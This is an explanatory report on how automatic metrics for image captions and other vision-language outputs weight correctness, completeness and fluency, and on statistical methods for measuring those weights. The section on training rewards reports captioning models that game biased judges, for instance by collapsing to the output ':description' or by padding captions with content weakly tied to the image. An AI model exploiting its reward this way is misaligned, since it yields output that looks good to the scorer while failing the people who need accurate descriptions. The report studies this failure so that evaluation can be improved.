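# Which quality criteria automatic metrics for vision-language generation favour, and whether they neglect factual grounding

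## Quality criteria, human ratings and automatic metrics

Automatic metrics for vision-language generation score the texts, such as captions, that AI systems write about images. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, clean training data and train new models, because asking people to rate every text would be slow and expensive. A good text should be true to the image, cover what matters in it, read well and stay reasonably short, and a single score has to weigh these qualities against each other. Many people suspect that the metrics usually favour fluent wording over truth. Whether they do depends on the kind of metric and on how much weight one thinks each quality should have.

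### Tasks and criteria

Most of these systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In image captioning, the model describes a whole image, in a sentence or at length. In visual question answering, it answers a question about an image, such as what colour a frisbee is. Document understanding is similar, but the image is a page and the answer is in its printed text and layout. In referring expression generation, the model writes a phrase that picks out one object, such as "the cup left of the lamp" on a table with several cups.

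Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*, collected human ratings for all four tasks. They expected correctness and completeness to matter for captions, and correctness and conciseness for both kinds of question answering. For referring expressions they expected completeness to matter, because a phrase that leaves out the distinguishing detail doesn't identify anything.

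Correctness is how accurately a text describes the image, and completeness is how much of the image's important content it covers. Captioning researchers often call correctness "precision" and completeness "recall". Fluency is grammatical and natural wording, which a rater can judge without the image. Conciseness means conveying the content without needless words. Oi and colleagues add clarity, which is how easily a reader understands the text. Correctness depends on factual grounding, which means that the image supports what the text claims. A claim about something the image does not show is a hallucination.

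Of the five, completeness depends most on the situation, because someone has to decide what is important. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) give the example of a park photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A careful description of the gazebo is useful to a reader of the Wikipedia article on gazebos but useless in the article on sculpture, even though it is still accurate.

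Captions of the same image can rank differently on different criteria. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated several captions of a photograph of an otter with two frisbees. One model's caption, "A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees", is accurate but ungrammatical, so it received 5 out of 5 for correctness and lost 0.1 points for fluency. Another model's caption, "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground", is fluent but gets both the animal and the number of frisbees wrong. It received 3 for correctness and no fluency penalty.

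A third caption, "A small animal laying on a rock with three frisbees", was vaguer. It miscounts the frisbees, which lowered its correctness score to 4. Calling the otter "a small animal" is accurate but tells the reader little, and the caption received only 3 for completeness, while the other two received 4.

Kasai and colleagues compute a caption's total score by averaging correctness and completeness, then subtracting penalties for problems such as bad grammar. The otter caption scores 4.4. The dog caption and the small-animal caption both score 3.5, although the first names the wrong animal and the second doesn't name it at all. The total does not reflect this difference, which matters a good deal to a reader who cannot see the picture.

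There is also a trade-off between correctness and completeness. A system can avoid nearly all errors by saying almost nothing. Kasai and colleagues would give the caption "there is something on something" full marks for correctness and the lowest mark for completeness. Because a system can also raise its completeness by listing everything in view, they deduct half a point from captions that include details as minor as a sunbather's bent knees and the stripes on the umbrella.

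### Three kinds of metric

Metrics differ first in their inputs. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) sorts them by whether they use the image, human-written captions or both.

An overlap metric scores how similar the wording of the evaluated text is to one or more reference texts that people wrote for the same image. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts the word sequences that the texts share. CIDEr, designed for captions, gives more weight to distinctive sequences. These metrics do not use the image, so a true detail does not raise the score if no reference mentions it.

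An image-text similarity metric compares a text directly with the image, without reference texts. A model trained to match pictures with captions converts the image and the text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and the score is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The best-known example, CLIPScore, uses CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

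A VLM judge is a vision-language model that takes the image, the text and written instructions, and returns a rating or a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) compares the common formats, in which the judge scores a single answer, chooses between two, or scores an answer alongside a reference.

Some metrics fit more than one of these categories. RefCLIPScore adds reference texts to CLIPScore, and CLAIR uses a language model to compare a caption with references without showing the model the image.

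Researchers test a metric through meta-evaluation. They collect human ratings of a set of texts, score the same texts with the metric and measure how well the two agree. Sarto and colleagues describe the usual datasets. In Flickr8k-Expert, raters scored image-caption pairs on a four-point scale from unrelated to accurate. In Pascal-50S, raters chose the better of two captions, and a metric's accuracy is the share of pairs on which its choice matches theirs. Polaris is larger, with 131,000 judgments from 550 people, and includes captions from ten models.

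How well a metric correlates with human ratings depends partly on what the raters had to judge. Raters using a scale that runs from unrelated to accurate have little reason to reward extra coverage, so a metric that tracks coverage may look worse on their ratings than on a dataset of general preferences. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) points out that most studies report only aggregate correlations. A metric can track completeness well, miss many factual errors, and still correlate respectably with overall ratings.

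### What developers do with the number

Kasai and colleagues point out that automatic scoring shortens development cycles. A team can score thousands of captions after every change to a model. Leaderboards need a single score to rank models, filters need one to apply a threshold, and the usual training algorithms need one to maximise.

Automatic metrics are used most visibly to choose between models. *ViTCoP* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up vision-language models, reports captioning results on three datasets by CIDEr alone. It also tests hallucination on a separate benchmark, but CIDEr scores the captions themselves by their overlap with references. If a faster model dropped true details that the references also leave out, CIDEr would not show the loss.

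Web pages supply billions of images with attached text, but much of that text has little to do with the picture. Developers therefore filter the data by computing a CLIP similarity for each image-text pair and discarding pairs with low scores. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), this method produced the public collections LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion. Developers also apply it to machine-made captions. *BlendFusion* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe computer-rendered images and can optionally remove images whose CLIPScore falls below a threshold.

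Any preference in the score then passes into the data. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes how CLIP recognises printed words well, so an image that contains the words of its caption can score very high whatever it depicts. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CLIP filtering on the DataComp collection, found that the filter removed material about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions at higher rates. The score can also miss small errors. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) keeps the 70 percent of pairs with the highest similarity, but only to remove coarse mismatches, and adds a second step that checks individual phrases. A caption with the right scene and one wrong detail can easily pass the first step, and a model later trained on it learns the wrong detail too.

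The effect is strongest when the score serves as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a captioning model writes several captions, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score well, so even a slight bias in the score can become a strong one in the captions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small captioning model with two different judges. With one, which favoured short captions, the output shrank until the model produced only ":description". The paper attributes this to the judge's training data, which contained many short captions that mention only the main objects. The other judge favoured long captions, and the model learned to write long passages with only a weak connection to the image.

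*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a less extreme case. When a judge gave each caption one overall score from 0 to 10, training quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions also became shorter and left out more facts. The paper also tested a reward that counts errors separately and weights them explicitly. With equal weights for all errors, the trained model averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per image. With heavier weights on severe errors, hallucinations fell to 1.32 and missing facts rose to 0.92. The model that counted these errors had also supplied the training rewards, and human experts who audited about 300 of its labels found 87 percent of them correct, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Still, the result is direct evidence that the weights inside a score shape what a model writes. *CCCaption* (2026) responds to similar problems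 by rewarding completeness and correctness separately.

### When is a weight too high?

Every score that combines criteria gives each some weight, even if its designers didn't choose the weights. Judging whether a metric over-weights fluency or completeness requires a standard to compare it with. Three standards are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions.

The simplest way to combine scores is to weight them equally. Oi and colleagues include this option, a plain average of their five criteria. The result depends on how one divides quality into criteria. Clarity, fluency and conciseness all concern the writing, so together they hold three fifths of the weight. Choosing equal weights is therefore also a decision about how much truth counts. A caption that earns 5 on each of the three writing criteria and 1 on both correctness and completeness averages 3.4. A true and complete caption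 in dreadful prose, with the scores reversed, averages 2.6. Under the formula of Kasai and colleagues, the false caption would get 1, and the true one would start from 5 and lose only the penalties for its prose.

Another standard is people's overall ratings of a text. Raters don't say how much weight they give each quality, but a regression can estimate it. Kreiss and colleagues did this with 16 blind and low-vision participants, who rated 68 image descriptions in the context of Wikipedia articles. How easily participants could imagine the picture (coefficient 0.42) and how relevant the details were to the article (0.44) predicted the overall ratings about equally well.

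Weights of this kind depend on who gave the ratings. The blind and low-vision participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while the sighted participants in the same study did not. The regression also has no term for correctness, and the blind and low-vision participants had no picture to check the descriptions against. A developer can use their ratings to learn what makes a description helpful if it is true, but the ratings are a poor guide to how heavily a metric should penalise a false one.

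A particular use can set its own standard of quality. *CANVAS* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that blind users put too much trust in confidently worded captions. Correctness arguably deserves more weight for these users than their own ratings give it, because they are the least able to notice an error.

*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) identifies what blind and low-vision pedestrians need from scene descriptions. Six blind and low-vision participants rated descriptions of street scenes on criteria that included whether they reduced fear and whether one could act on them. The participants wanted directions, and distances in metres or steps, instead of general warnings to watch out for cars. They were divided on how to balance detail and brevity. Kim and colleagues turned these findings into criteria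 that sighted raters could check against the image, including accurate directions and distances, identification of hazards and absence of hallucination. General caption metrics do not score most of these criteria separately.

How much each criterion should count depends on the use. Kasai and colleagues suggest that on social media completeness can matter more than correctness, because captions there should engage the reader. A metric that favours coverage even with some loss of accuracy might suit that purpose well, but it would be a bad way to choose a system that guides someone across a road. Most current metrics weight the criteria in a fixed way, which users have to work out for themselves. Sarto and colleagues would like future metrics to let users set these priorities.

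## How to tell which criteria a score favours

Researchers usually work out which criteria a metric favours by asking people to rate the same texts on each criterion separately, then correlating the metric's scores with each set of ratings. *GroundCap* (2025), which introduces a dataset of visually grounded captions, did this for seven automatic metrics. No correlation exceeded 0.20 in absolute value, and the strongest was a negative one between the overlap metric ROUGE-L and ratings of the description's accuracy.

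A metric's correlation with a criterion depends on the metric, but also on how much the rated texts differ on that criterion and on whether the criteria rise and fall together. So the usual assumption that a metric favours the criterion it correlates with best can be badly wrong.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For metric scores m and human ratings q, it is

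r = cov(m, q) / (σ_m σ_q)

The covariance, cov(m, q), is positive when high scores go with high ratings. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the units, so researchers can compare a metric that runs from 0 to 1 with ratings on a five-point scale. The division also discards the weight, which is the number of points the score moves when a rating rises by one. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks.

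Kendall's tau uses only the order of the texts. A pair of texts is concordant if the metric and the raters put them in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. But human ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes two common corrections. Tau-b accounts for ties in both the scores and the ratings, while tau-c adjusts for the number of values on the rating scale.

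Pairwise accuracy, which researchers also use on Pascal-50S, is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, excluding pairs the raters scored equally. Suppose raters rank four captions A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D. The two orders match on five of the six pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 0.83 and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A metric that guessed at random would average 0.5 on pairwise accuracy and 0 on tau.

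Researchers can compute any of these measures over individual texts or over each system's average score. Published figures are hard to compare in either case. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), papers that introduce metrics validate them on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation measures and significance tests.

### Why a correlation is not a weight

Suppose a metric's score is a weighted sum of a text's ratings:

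m = Σ b_c q_c + error

Here q_c is the rating on criterion c, and b_c is its implicit weight, which is how many points the score changes when that rating rises by one and the other ratings stay fixed. The error covers everything else that affects the score.

Suppose a metric's score is the sum of a caption's correctness and fluency ratings, with a weight of 1 each and no error. In a set of captions, the two ratings are independent, with standard deviations of 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for fluency. The score's standard deviation is then √(1.0² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, so its correlation is 1.0/1.02 ≈ 0.98 with correctness and 0.2/1.02 ≈ 0.20 with fluency. Someone who saw only these correlations would conclude that the metric nearly ignores fluency, although losing a point of fluency lowers the score as much as losing a point of correctness. If both standard deviations were 1.0, both correlations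 would be about 0.71. The uneven case is realistic for captions, because their fluency ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

Correlation can also make a metric seem to favour a criterion that has no effect on its score. Suppose a metric measures correctness perfectly and gives fluency no weight. If correctness and fluency correlate at 0.6 in the rated captions, the metric also correlates with fluency at 0.6, even though rewriting a caption in broken grammar would not change its score.

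Both effects appear in the general formula for two criteria, where ρ is the correlation between correctness (C) and fluency (F):

r(m, F) = (b_F σ_F + b_C ρ σ_C) / σ_m

The weight on fluency, b_F, is multiplied by the spread of the fluency ratings. The second term depends on the weight on correctness and can be large even when b_F is zero.

Statisticians know the problem from composite indicators such as university rankings. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a dean who scores staff by a plain average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. If the dean gives all three the same variance, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the squared correlations become 0.23 for publications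 and 0.66 for each of the other two. Publications then seem to count about a third as much as teaching, although the formula weights them equally. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a way to adjust for these correlations so that each component contributes as much variance as the designer intended. This helps in building a score from known parts but not in diagnosing a finished metric.

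Correlations instead show which criterion's differences account for the ranking of these particular texts. That is useful for reading a leaderboard but much less so for choosing a training reward, because a model in training can move towards texts unlike any in the test set. In the first example above, a model could gain as much reward by improving its grammar as by correcting its facts, as long as its grammar could still be improved.

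Criteria often correlate, partly because a weak system tends to be bad at several things at once. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) reports that the correlation between systems' average adequacy and average fluency ranged from 0.08 to 0.81 across eleven sets of machine translations. Adequacy, the nearest counterpart of correctness, is how well a translation conveys the meaning of its source.

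Raters add to the correlation between criteria through the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the ratings on the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges rate one criterion at a time for this reason. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowd workers separated four criteria of summary quality far less sharply than experts did. When raters don't separate the criteria well, a metric that tracks only one of them will seem to track them all.

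A metric trained on human ratings can also correlate well with them because it has memorised some of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, compared three large collections of caption ratings and found that Spica's training set contained 68 percent of Polaris's test samples, nearly always with identical ratings. When they retrained the metric Pearl without the duplicates, its tau on Polaris fell from 0.61 to 0.58, mainly because it did worse on the duplicated captions. For another metric, DENEB, the effect was below 0.01. The papers that introduced these metrics used test sets that barely overlapped with their training data, so the problem arises mainly in later comparisons across collections.

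### Estimating the weights

#### Multiple regression

Multiple regression estimates all the weights b_c at once by finding the values that best predict the metric's scores from the ratings on every criterion. In the example where the metric ignored fluency, a regression on both criteria would give fluency a weight of zero, because fluency ratings don't improve the prediction once correctness is included.

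Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, used this method on text metrics built on language models such as BERT, which developers designed to go beyond counting shared words. They used regression to predict each metric's scores from four kinds of similarity between two sentences: meaning (rated by people), syntax, word forms and shared words. On translation data, MoverScore still relied more on shared words than on meaning, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.28. For BLEURT, which its developers trained on human ratings, meaning had the largest coefficient, at 0.48 against 0.30 for shared words.

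Kaster and colleagues standardised every variable by dividing it by its standard deviation, which is sensible when the variables have no common scale. But a standardised coefficient equals the weight multiplied by σ_c/σ_m, so it depends on the spread of the ratings. In the equal-weights example, a standardised regression would return 0.98 and 0.20, the same misleading figures as the correlations. Only a regression on the raw ratings would recover the two equal weights.

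A regression can also attribute the effect of a factor it leaves out to one it includes. When Kaster and colleagues studied metrics that compare a translation directly with its source, their four factors explained the scores poorly. For XMoverScore on Chinese-to-English translation, R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for, was 0.39. When they added a measure of how badly the metric handles good translations between the two languages, R² rose to 0.68, while the coefficient of meaning fell from 0.37 to 0.18 and that of shared words from 0.40 to 0.18. In captioning, length is an obvious candidate for such a factor, since longer captions tend to be more complete.

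Narrow ranges and correlated criteria also cause problems for regression, though they make its estimates uncertain rather than biased. Other things being equal, estimating the weight of a criterion with a standard deviation of 0.2 takes 25 times as many captions as estimating one with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the same precision. A correlation of 0.8 between two criteria almost triples the number needed. A few hundred captions with nearly perfect grammar may therefore be too few to show how bad grammar affects the metric's score.

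Noise in the ratings is more misleading, because it can produce a weight for a criterion that the metric ignores. Suppose again that a metric equals true correctness, and that true correctness and fluency have equal spread and correlate at 0.6. People rate fluency perfectly, but only 70 percent of the variance in their correctness ratings reflects real differences. Even with unlimited data, a regression would then give correctness a weight of 0.60 and fluency a weight of 0.24, because the fluency ratings carry some information about true correctness that the noisy correctness ratings have lost. Judging the facts in a detailed caption is harder than judging its grammar, so this error could easily make metrics appear to favour fluency more than they do.

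The weighted sum may also be the wrong model. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a check for language-model judges that give both criterion scores and an overall verdict. The check regresses the verdict on the criterion scores, once as a weighted sum and once with squares and products of the scores added, and keeps the higher R². The paper reports values from 0.10 for one judge to 0.74 for another. At 0.10, the criterion scores explain only about a tenth of the variance in the verdicts, so fitted weights would be a poor guide to how the judge reaches them.

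The regression weights also depend on whose ratings are used. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of text answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute judgments. The fitted weights were stable within a judge, with split-half reliability above 0.91, but correlated at only 0.61 on average between judges.

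Such weights show how strongly a judge's verdicts depend on its own ratings of each attribute. A judge that puts correctness first but misses most factual errors would still get a high weight for correctness. If the regression used human ratings of correctness instead, the same judge would get a low weight, because its verdicts would barely respond to real errors. Testing whether a metric neglects factual grounding therefore requires the regression on human ratings, while repairing the judge requires both. Judges disagree partly because they perceive the answers differently. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time, compared with an average of 86 percent across all attributes.

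#### Matched pairs

Researchers can also compare texts that have equal ratings on the other criteria, instead of adjusting for those criteria statistically. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, did this for translation with data from WMT, an annual conference that tests translation systems and metrics. Professional annotators mark each error in a translation with a type and a severity, and every error carries a penalty. Shayegh and colleagues added up the adequacy and fluency penalties separately. They then took pairs of translations of the same sentence with equal fluency penalties but different adequacy penalties, and divided the difference in metric score by the difference in adequacy. They did the same for fluency, using pairs with equal adequacy penalties.

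| Score | Adequacy, raw | Fluency, raw | Adequacy, normalised | Fluency, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total human penalty | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 0.353 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.379 | 0.257 | 0.591 | 0.160 |
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.489 | 0.122 |
| BLEU | 1.201 | 0.755 | 0.383 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.212 | 0.231 |

The raw columns give the change in score per penalty point. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each metric has its own scale. The normalised columns account for how widely the penalties and scores vary. In the top row, a point of adequacy and a point of fluency count equally towards the total human penalty, because it is their sum. After normalisation, adequacy has much more weight, because translations differ more in adequacy than in fluency. This is the same effect as in the equal-weights example, here in real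 data. MetricX-24, a metric trained on human ratings, weights adequacy about 1.5 times as much as fluency per point, and 3.7 times as much after normalisation. Gemma 3 favours fluency, as expected of a language model that scores only how predictable the translation is as text.

Annotators can give a mistranslation a heavier penalty than a clumsy phrase, so weighting every penalty point equally can still weight some errors more than others. The penalties that annotators assign therefore already include some of the preference for adequacy.

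Matching does not require assuming that the score is a weighted sum, but it uses only pairs that have equal ratings on the other criteria. With only two criteria, many pairs qualify. A caption study that matched on completeness, fluency, conciseness and clarity to isolate correctness would discard most of its data. Captions with equal correctness but clearly different fluency would be especially scarce because few captions read badly. Two captions with the same rating on a coarse scale may also still differ in quality.

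#### Controlled edits

A researcher can edit a caption to change one criterion at a time, rather than search for captions that happen to differ in only one. In the caption "An otter is lying on the sand next to two frisbees", changing "An" to "A" harms only fluency, and changing "two" to "three" harms only correctness. The fall in the metric's score after each edit shows how it responds to that kind of error. Correlations between criteria in the original captions can't confuse the result, because the researcher controls what changes. Editing the image instead can make a caption false without changing its wording.

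Kaster and colleagues used edits to check their regression. For 1,452 sentences, they compared a professional translator's paraphrase, which shared few words with the original, with a false version made by shuffling the nouns. The metrics clearly gave the false versions higher scores, as the regression's large coefficients for shared words had suggested. In a second test, on 100 sentences from an existing dataset, the true paraphrases shared nearly as many words with the original as the false versions did, and the metrics slightly favoured the paraphrases.

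This method is limited because an edit rarely changes only the criterion it is meant to test. One of the shuffled sentences reads "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California", which is ungrammatical as well as false. If a metric lowered its score for that sentence, either fault could be responsible. Artificial errors may also differ from the ones that models make. Current systems seldom write "A otter", but they do add plausible objects that aren't in the picture, and a metric could reliably catch the grammatical error yet miss the invented object.

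Comparing score drops across edits also requires knowing how serious each error is. If a wrong article lowers the score by 0.02 and a wrong number lowers it by 0.05, the metric may still give grammar too much weight if the wrong number is much worse for a reader. Researchers therefore have to ask people to rate the edited captions as well, or decide for themselves how serious each error is.

#### A standard from people's overall judgments

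To judge whether a weight is too high, researchers can run the same regression on people's overall ratings, as Kreiss and colleagues did, and compare the two sets of weights:

h = Σ a_c q_c + error

Here h is the overall human rating, and a_c is the weight that people implicitly give to criterion c. Because metrics and people use different scales, only the ratios between weights can be compared. If fluency has a fifth of the weight of correctness in human ratings but half the weight of correctness in a metric, the metric over-weights fluency relative to those ratings.

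Cao and colleagues used such weights to correct their judges. They kept each judge's attribute judgments and refitted only the weights to predict the preferred answers in 17 existing datasets. On new pairs, average agreement with the datasets' preference labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how the judges weighted the attributes rather than how they assessed them.

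However, the standard changes with the data. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of the 17 datasets and less wordy in another. The human regression also has all the problems of the metric regression, and halo effects are worse because the same person often gives both the overall rating and the criterion ratings. Its weights describe what a group of raters rewarded, and those raters may have missed some errors.

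### How the choice of systems tilts the result

Most metric papers report only agreement with a total human score. That total itself favours some criteria over others, and which ones it favours depends partly on the systems the organisers included.

Shayegh and colleagues measured this bias on five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. Adequacy and fluency ranked the two systems in opposite orders in 26 to 33 percent of system pairs, so a metric could agree with only one of them on those pairs. The total human score adds the penalties for both criteria, so the criterion whose penalties vary more between systems largely determines the ranking. The variance of the systems' average penalties was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, averaged over the five datasets. The total agreed with adequacy on 96 percent of system pairs and with fluency on 76 percent. A metric that tracks adequacy therefore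 has an advantage when it is judged against the total score.

The larger variance in adequacy scores could have two causes. Annotators may penalise adequacy errors more heavily because they consider them more serious, a judgment that may be worth keeping. Or the systems tested may happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To separate these causes, Shayegh and colleagues used the F-statistic, which for each criterion divides the variation between the systems' averages by the variation among the translations within each system. If annotators doubled every adequacy penalty, both kinds of variation would quadruple and F would stay the same. F averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, which points to the choice of systems.

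F isn't a weight either, because it grows with the number of translations and falls when a system's own output is uneven. It is useful for comparing two criteria on the same dataset.

To test the metrics in a more balanced way, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems out of the real translations. One received the most adequate available translation of every sentence, another the second most adequate, and so on, and they did the same for fluency. When these systems replaced the real ones, the same metrics ranked differently by pairwise accuracy. CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first to seventh of thirteen, and a version of MetricX that they had trained themselves rose from seventh to third.

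Shayegh and Kazemi object that artificial systems of this kind resemble nothing that anyone would build. They keep the real systems and give each one a weight in the meta-evaluation. They describe the resulting mix by a balance parameter,

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

where σ_a² and σ_f² are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency. At β = 1 the systems differ only in adequacy, and at β = 0 only in fluency. The spreads in the equal-weights example would give a β of 0.96. Variance is the right ingredient because it reflects the average squared gap between pairs of systems, and most measures of agreement work by comparing pairs. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, so Shayegh and Kazemi choose the one closest to equal weighting.

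Suppose system A averages 4 for correctness and 4.5 for fluency, system B 2 and 4.5, and system C 4 and 3.5. With equal weights, β is 0.80. The least distorting weights that lower β to 0.50 are about 0.47 each for A and C and 0.07 for B. This balances the two criteria but almost ignores the one inaccurate system, and the three systems now carry only as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones. Shayegh and Kazemi track this effective number of systems and treat results as unreliable when it falls too far.

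In their eleven datasets, the β of the unweighted systems ranged from 0.23 for English to German in 2021 to 0.995 for Japanese to Chinese in 2024. It was below 0.5 in three of the eleven, so the tilt towards adequacy that Shayegh and colleagues found does not appear in every translation dataset. To test the reweighting, Shayegh and Kazemi added known amounts of adequacy and fluency signal to existing metrics. As β rose, the meta-evaluation increasingly favoured the versions with more adequacy signal. The ranking of several well-known metrics changed with β on Chinese to English in 2023, but hardly changed on English to German in 2024.

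The method cannot make fluency count as much as adequacy, whatever the weighting, if nearly all pairs of systems differ mainly in adequacy. The same β can also favour the two criteria differently in another dataset. When Shayegh and Kazemi left out a single system, the rankings of metrics changed even with β held fixed, so the balance between criteria explains only part of the instability.

All of these results come from translation. The same arithmetic applies to captions, but no published study appears to have computed the F-statistic or β for a caption benchmark. Adequacy penalties in translation cover both mistranslations and omissions, so a caption version would have to split adequacy into correctness and completeness and compare at least three variances.

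The nearest work on captions, by Zhang and colleagues, concerns the choice of captions instead of systems. In the benchmarks they studied, between about a quarter and almost nine tenths of the samples have the lowest possible human rating, mostly because the caption doesn't belong to the image at all. Zhang and colleagues show that tau-c over all samples splits exactly into two parts:

τ(all) = w_det × (2 AUC − 1) + w_rank × τ(above the lowest rating)

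AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen acceptable caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one. The left-hand part therefore measures how well the metric detects the lowest-rated captions, and the right-hand part measures how well it ranks the others. The two weights depend only on the make-up of the test set. For Polaris, where 24 percent of samples have the lowest rating, they are about 0.46 and 0.54. Recent metrics reach an AUC of about 0.96, which contributes 0.42 to their tau regardless of how they order the acceptable captions. Detecting the lowest-rated captions accounts for about 70 percent of the best metric's tau on Polaris and nearly all of it on Flickr8k-CF.

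A metric needs very little factual grounding to detect the worst captions. On Polaris and Spica, Zhang and colleagues compared each caption with its closest reference text, without using the image, and separated captions whose only rating was the lowest from all the others with an AUC of 0.98. Whether a test set includes the lowest-rated captions also affects which metric looks better. On the three most recent benchmarks, CLIPScore beats BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts single words, when all captions are included, but loses to it once the lowest-rated captions are removed.

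## What criterion-by-criterion human ratings show

Most collections of human ratings give each caption one overall score, which can't show which qualities a metric favours. Two studies collected separate ratings for each criterion and compared many metrics with those ratings. Kasai and colleagues built THumB (Transparent Human Benchmark) in 2021, when captioning models wrote a single short sentence. Oi and colleagues built MMHE (Multi-task Multi-criteria Human Evaluation), which covers four tasks and uses texts from vision-language models. They posted it in December 2024 and later revised it for LREC 2026, a conference on language resources. In 2025 two more groups published criterion-level ratings of much longer descriptions.

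### Short captions in THumB

THumB covers 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, each with five captions written by crowdworkers. For every photograph, Kasai and colleagues took one of the human captions and generated four more with the models Up-Down, Unified-VLP, VinVL-base and VinVL-large. Four of the paper's authors rated all 2,500 captions without knowing their source. One rater scored correctness and completeness from 1 to 5, and another checked the scores and changed them where necessary. Agreement was high, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86 for correctness and 0.82 for completeness.

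The total score is the average of the correctness and completeness ratings, minus penalties. Raters deducted 0.1 points for an error that a grammar checker could fix, 0.5 or more for a broken sentence, and between 0.5 and 2 for comments on someone's looks. They mentally corrected wrong details before judging completeness, so calling an otter a dog lowers only the correctness score. Without that rule, one mistake would lower both scores and the two criteria would be harder to tell apart.

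The table gives Pearson correlations between metric scores and these ratings. All columns but the last use only the machine captions.

| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Total | Total, human captions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| CIDEr | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| CLIPScore | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
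| RefCLIPScore without the image | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On the machine captions, CIDEr and CLIPScore agree with the total almost equally well, but CIDEr tracks correctness better and CLIPScore tracks completeness better. The bottom two rows show a similar contrast for RefCLIPScore. When Kasai and colleagues removed the image and compared captions only with reference texts, the metric's correlation with correctness rose and its correlation with completeness fell by half. They suggest that the image helps a metric account for important content that the references leave out. Somewhat surprisingly, comparing a caption with the image helps less with factual errors than comparing it with reference captions.

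Correlations can be misleading about weights, but the problem is small here. Because the penalties are tiny, the total is almost exactly the average of correctness (C) and completeness (K), so a metric's correlation with the total must be close to

r(m, total) ≈ (σ_C r(m, C) + σ_K r(m, K)) / (2 σ_total)

Fitting this equation to the published figures for all eight metrics in the study implies that the correctness and completeness ratings had similar spreads and were almost uncorrelated (about −0.04). Neither the spread of the ratings nor overlap between the criteria can therefore explain much of the contrast. Per rating point, CIDEr weights correctness about 1.3 times as heavily as completeness, while CLIPScore weights completeness about 1.6 times as heavily as correctness.

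These ratios are rough. Kasai and colleagues report 90 percent intervals of about ±0.05 around the correlations with the total. If the other correlations are about as uncertain, each gap of 0.09 between correctness and completeness is only about twice its standard error. Chance is less likely to explain both gaps, which run in opposite directions on the same captions, than either one alone.

No metric had a correlation of 0.1 or more with fluency, but there were few fluency faults to detect. The average fluency penalty was 0.01 points and the smallest possible penalty is 0.1, so fewer than one caption in ten can have had a fault. Kasai and colleagues conclude that fluency no longer matters for ranking models on MSCOCO. That seems right for models like these, but the ratings don't show how a metric would score a badly written caption.

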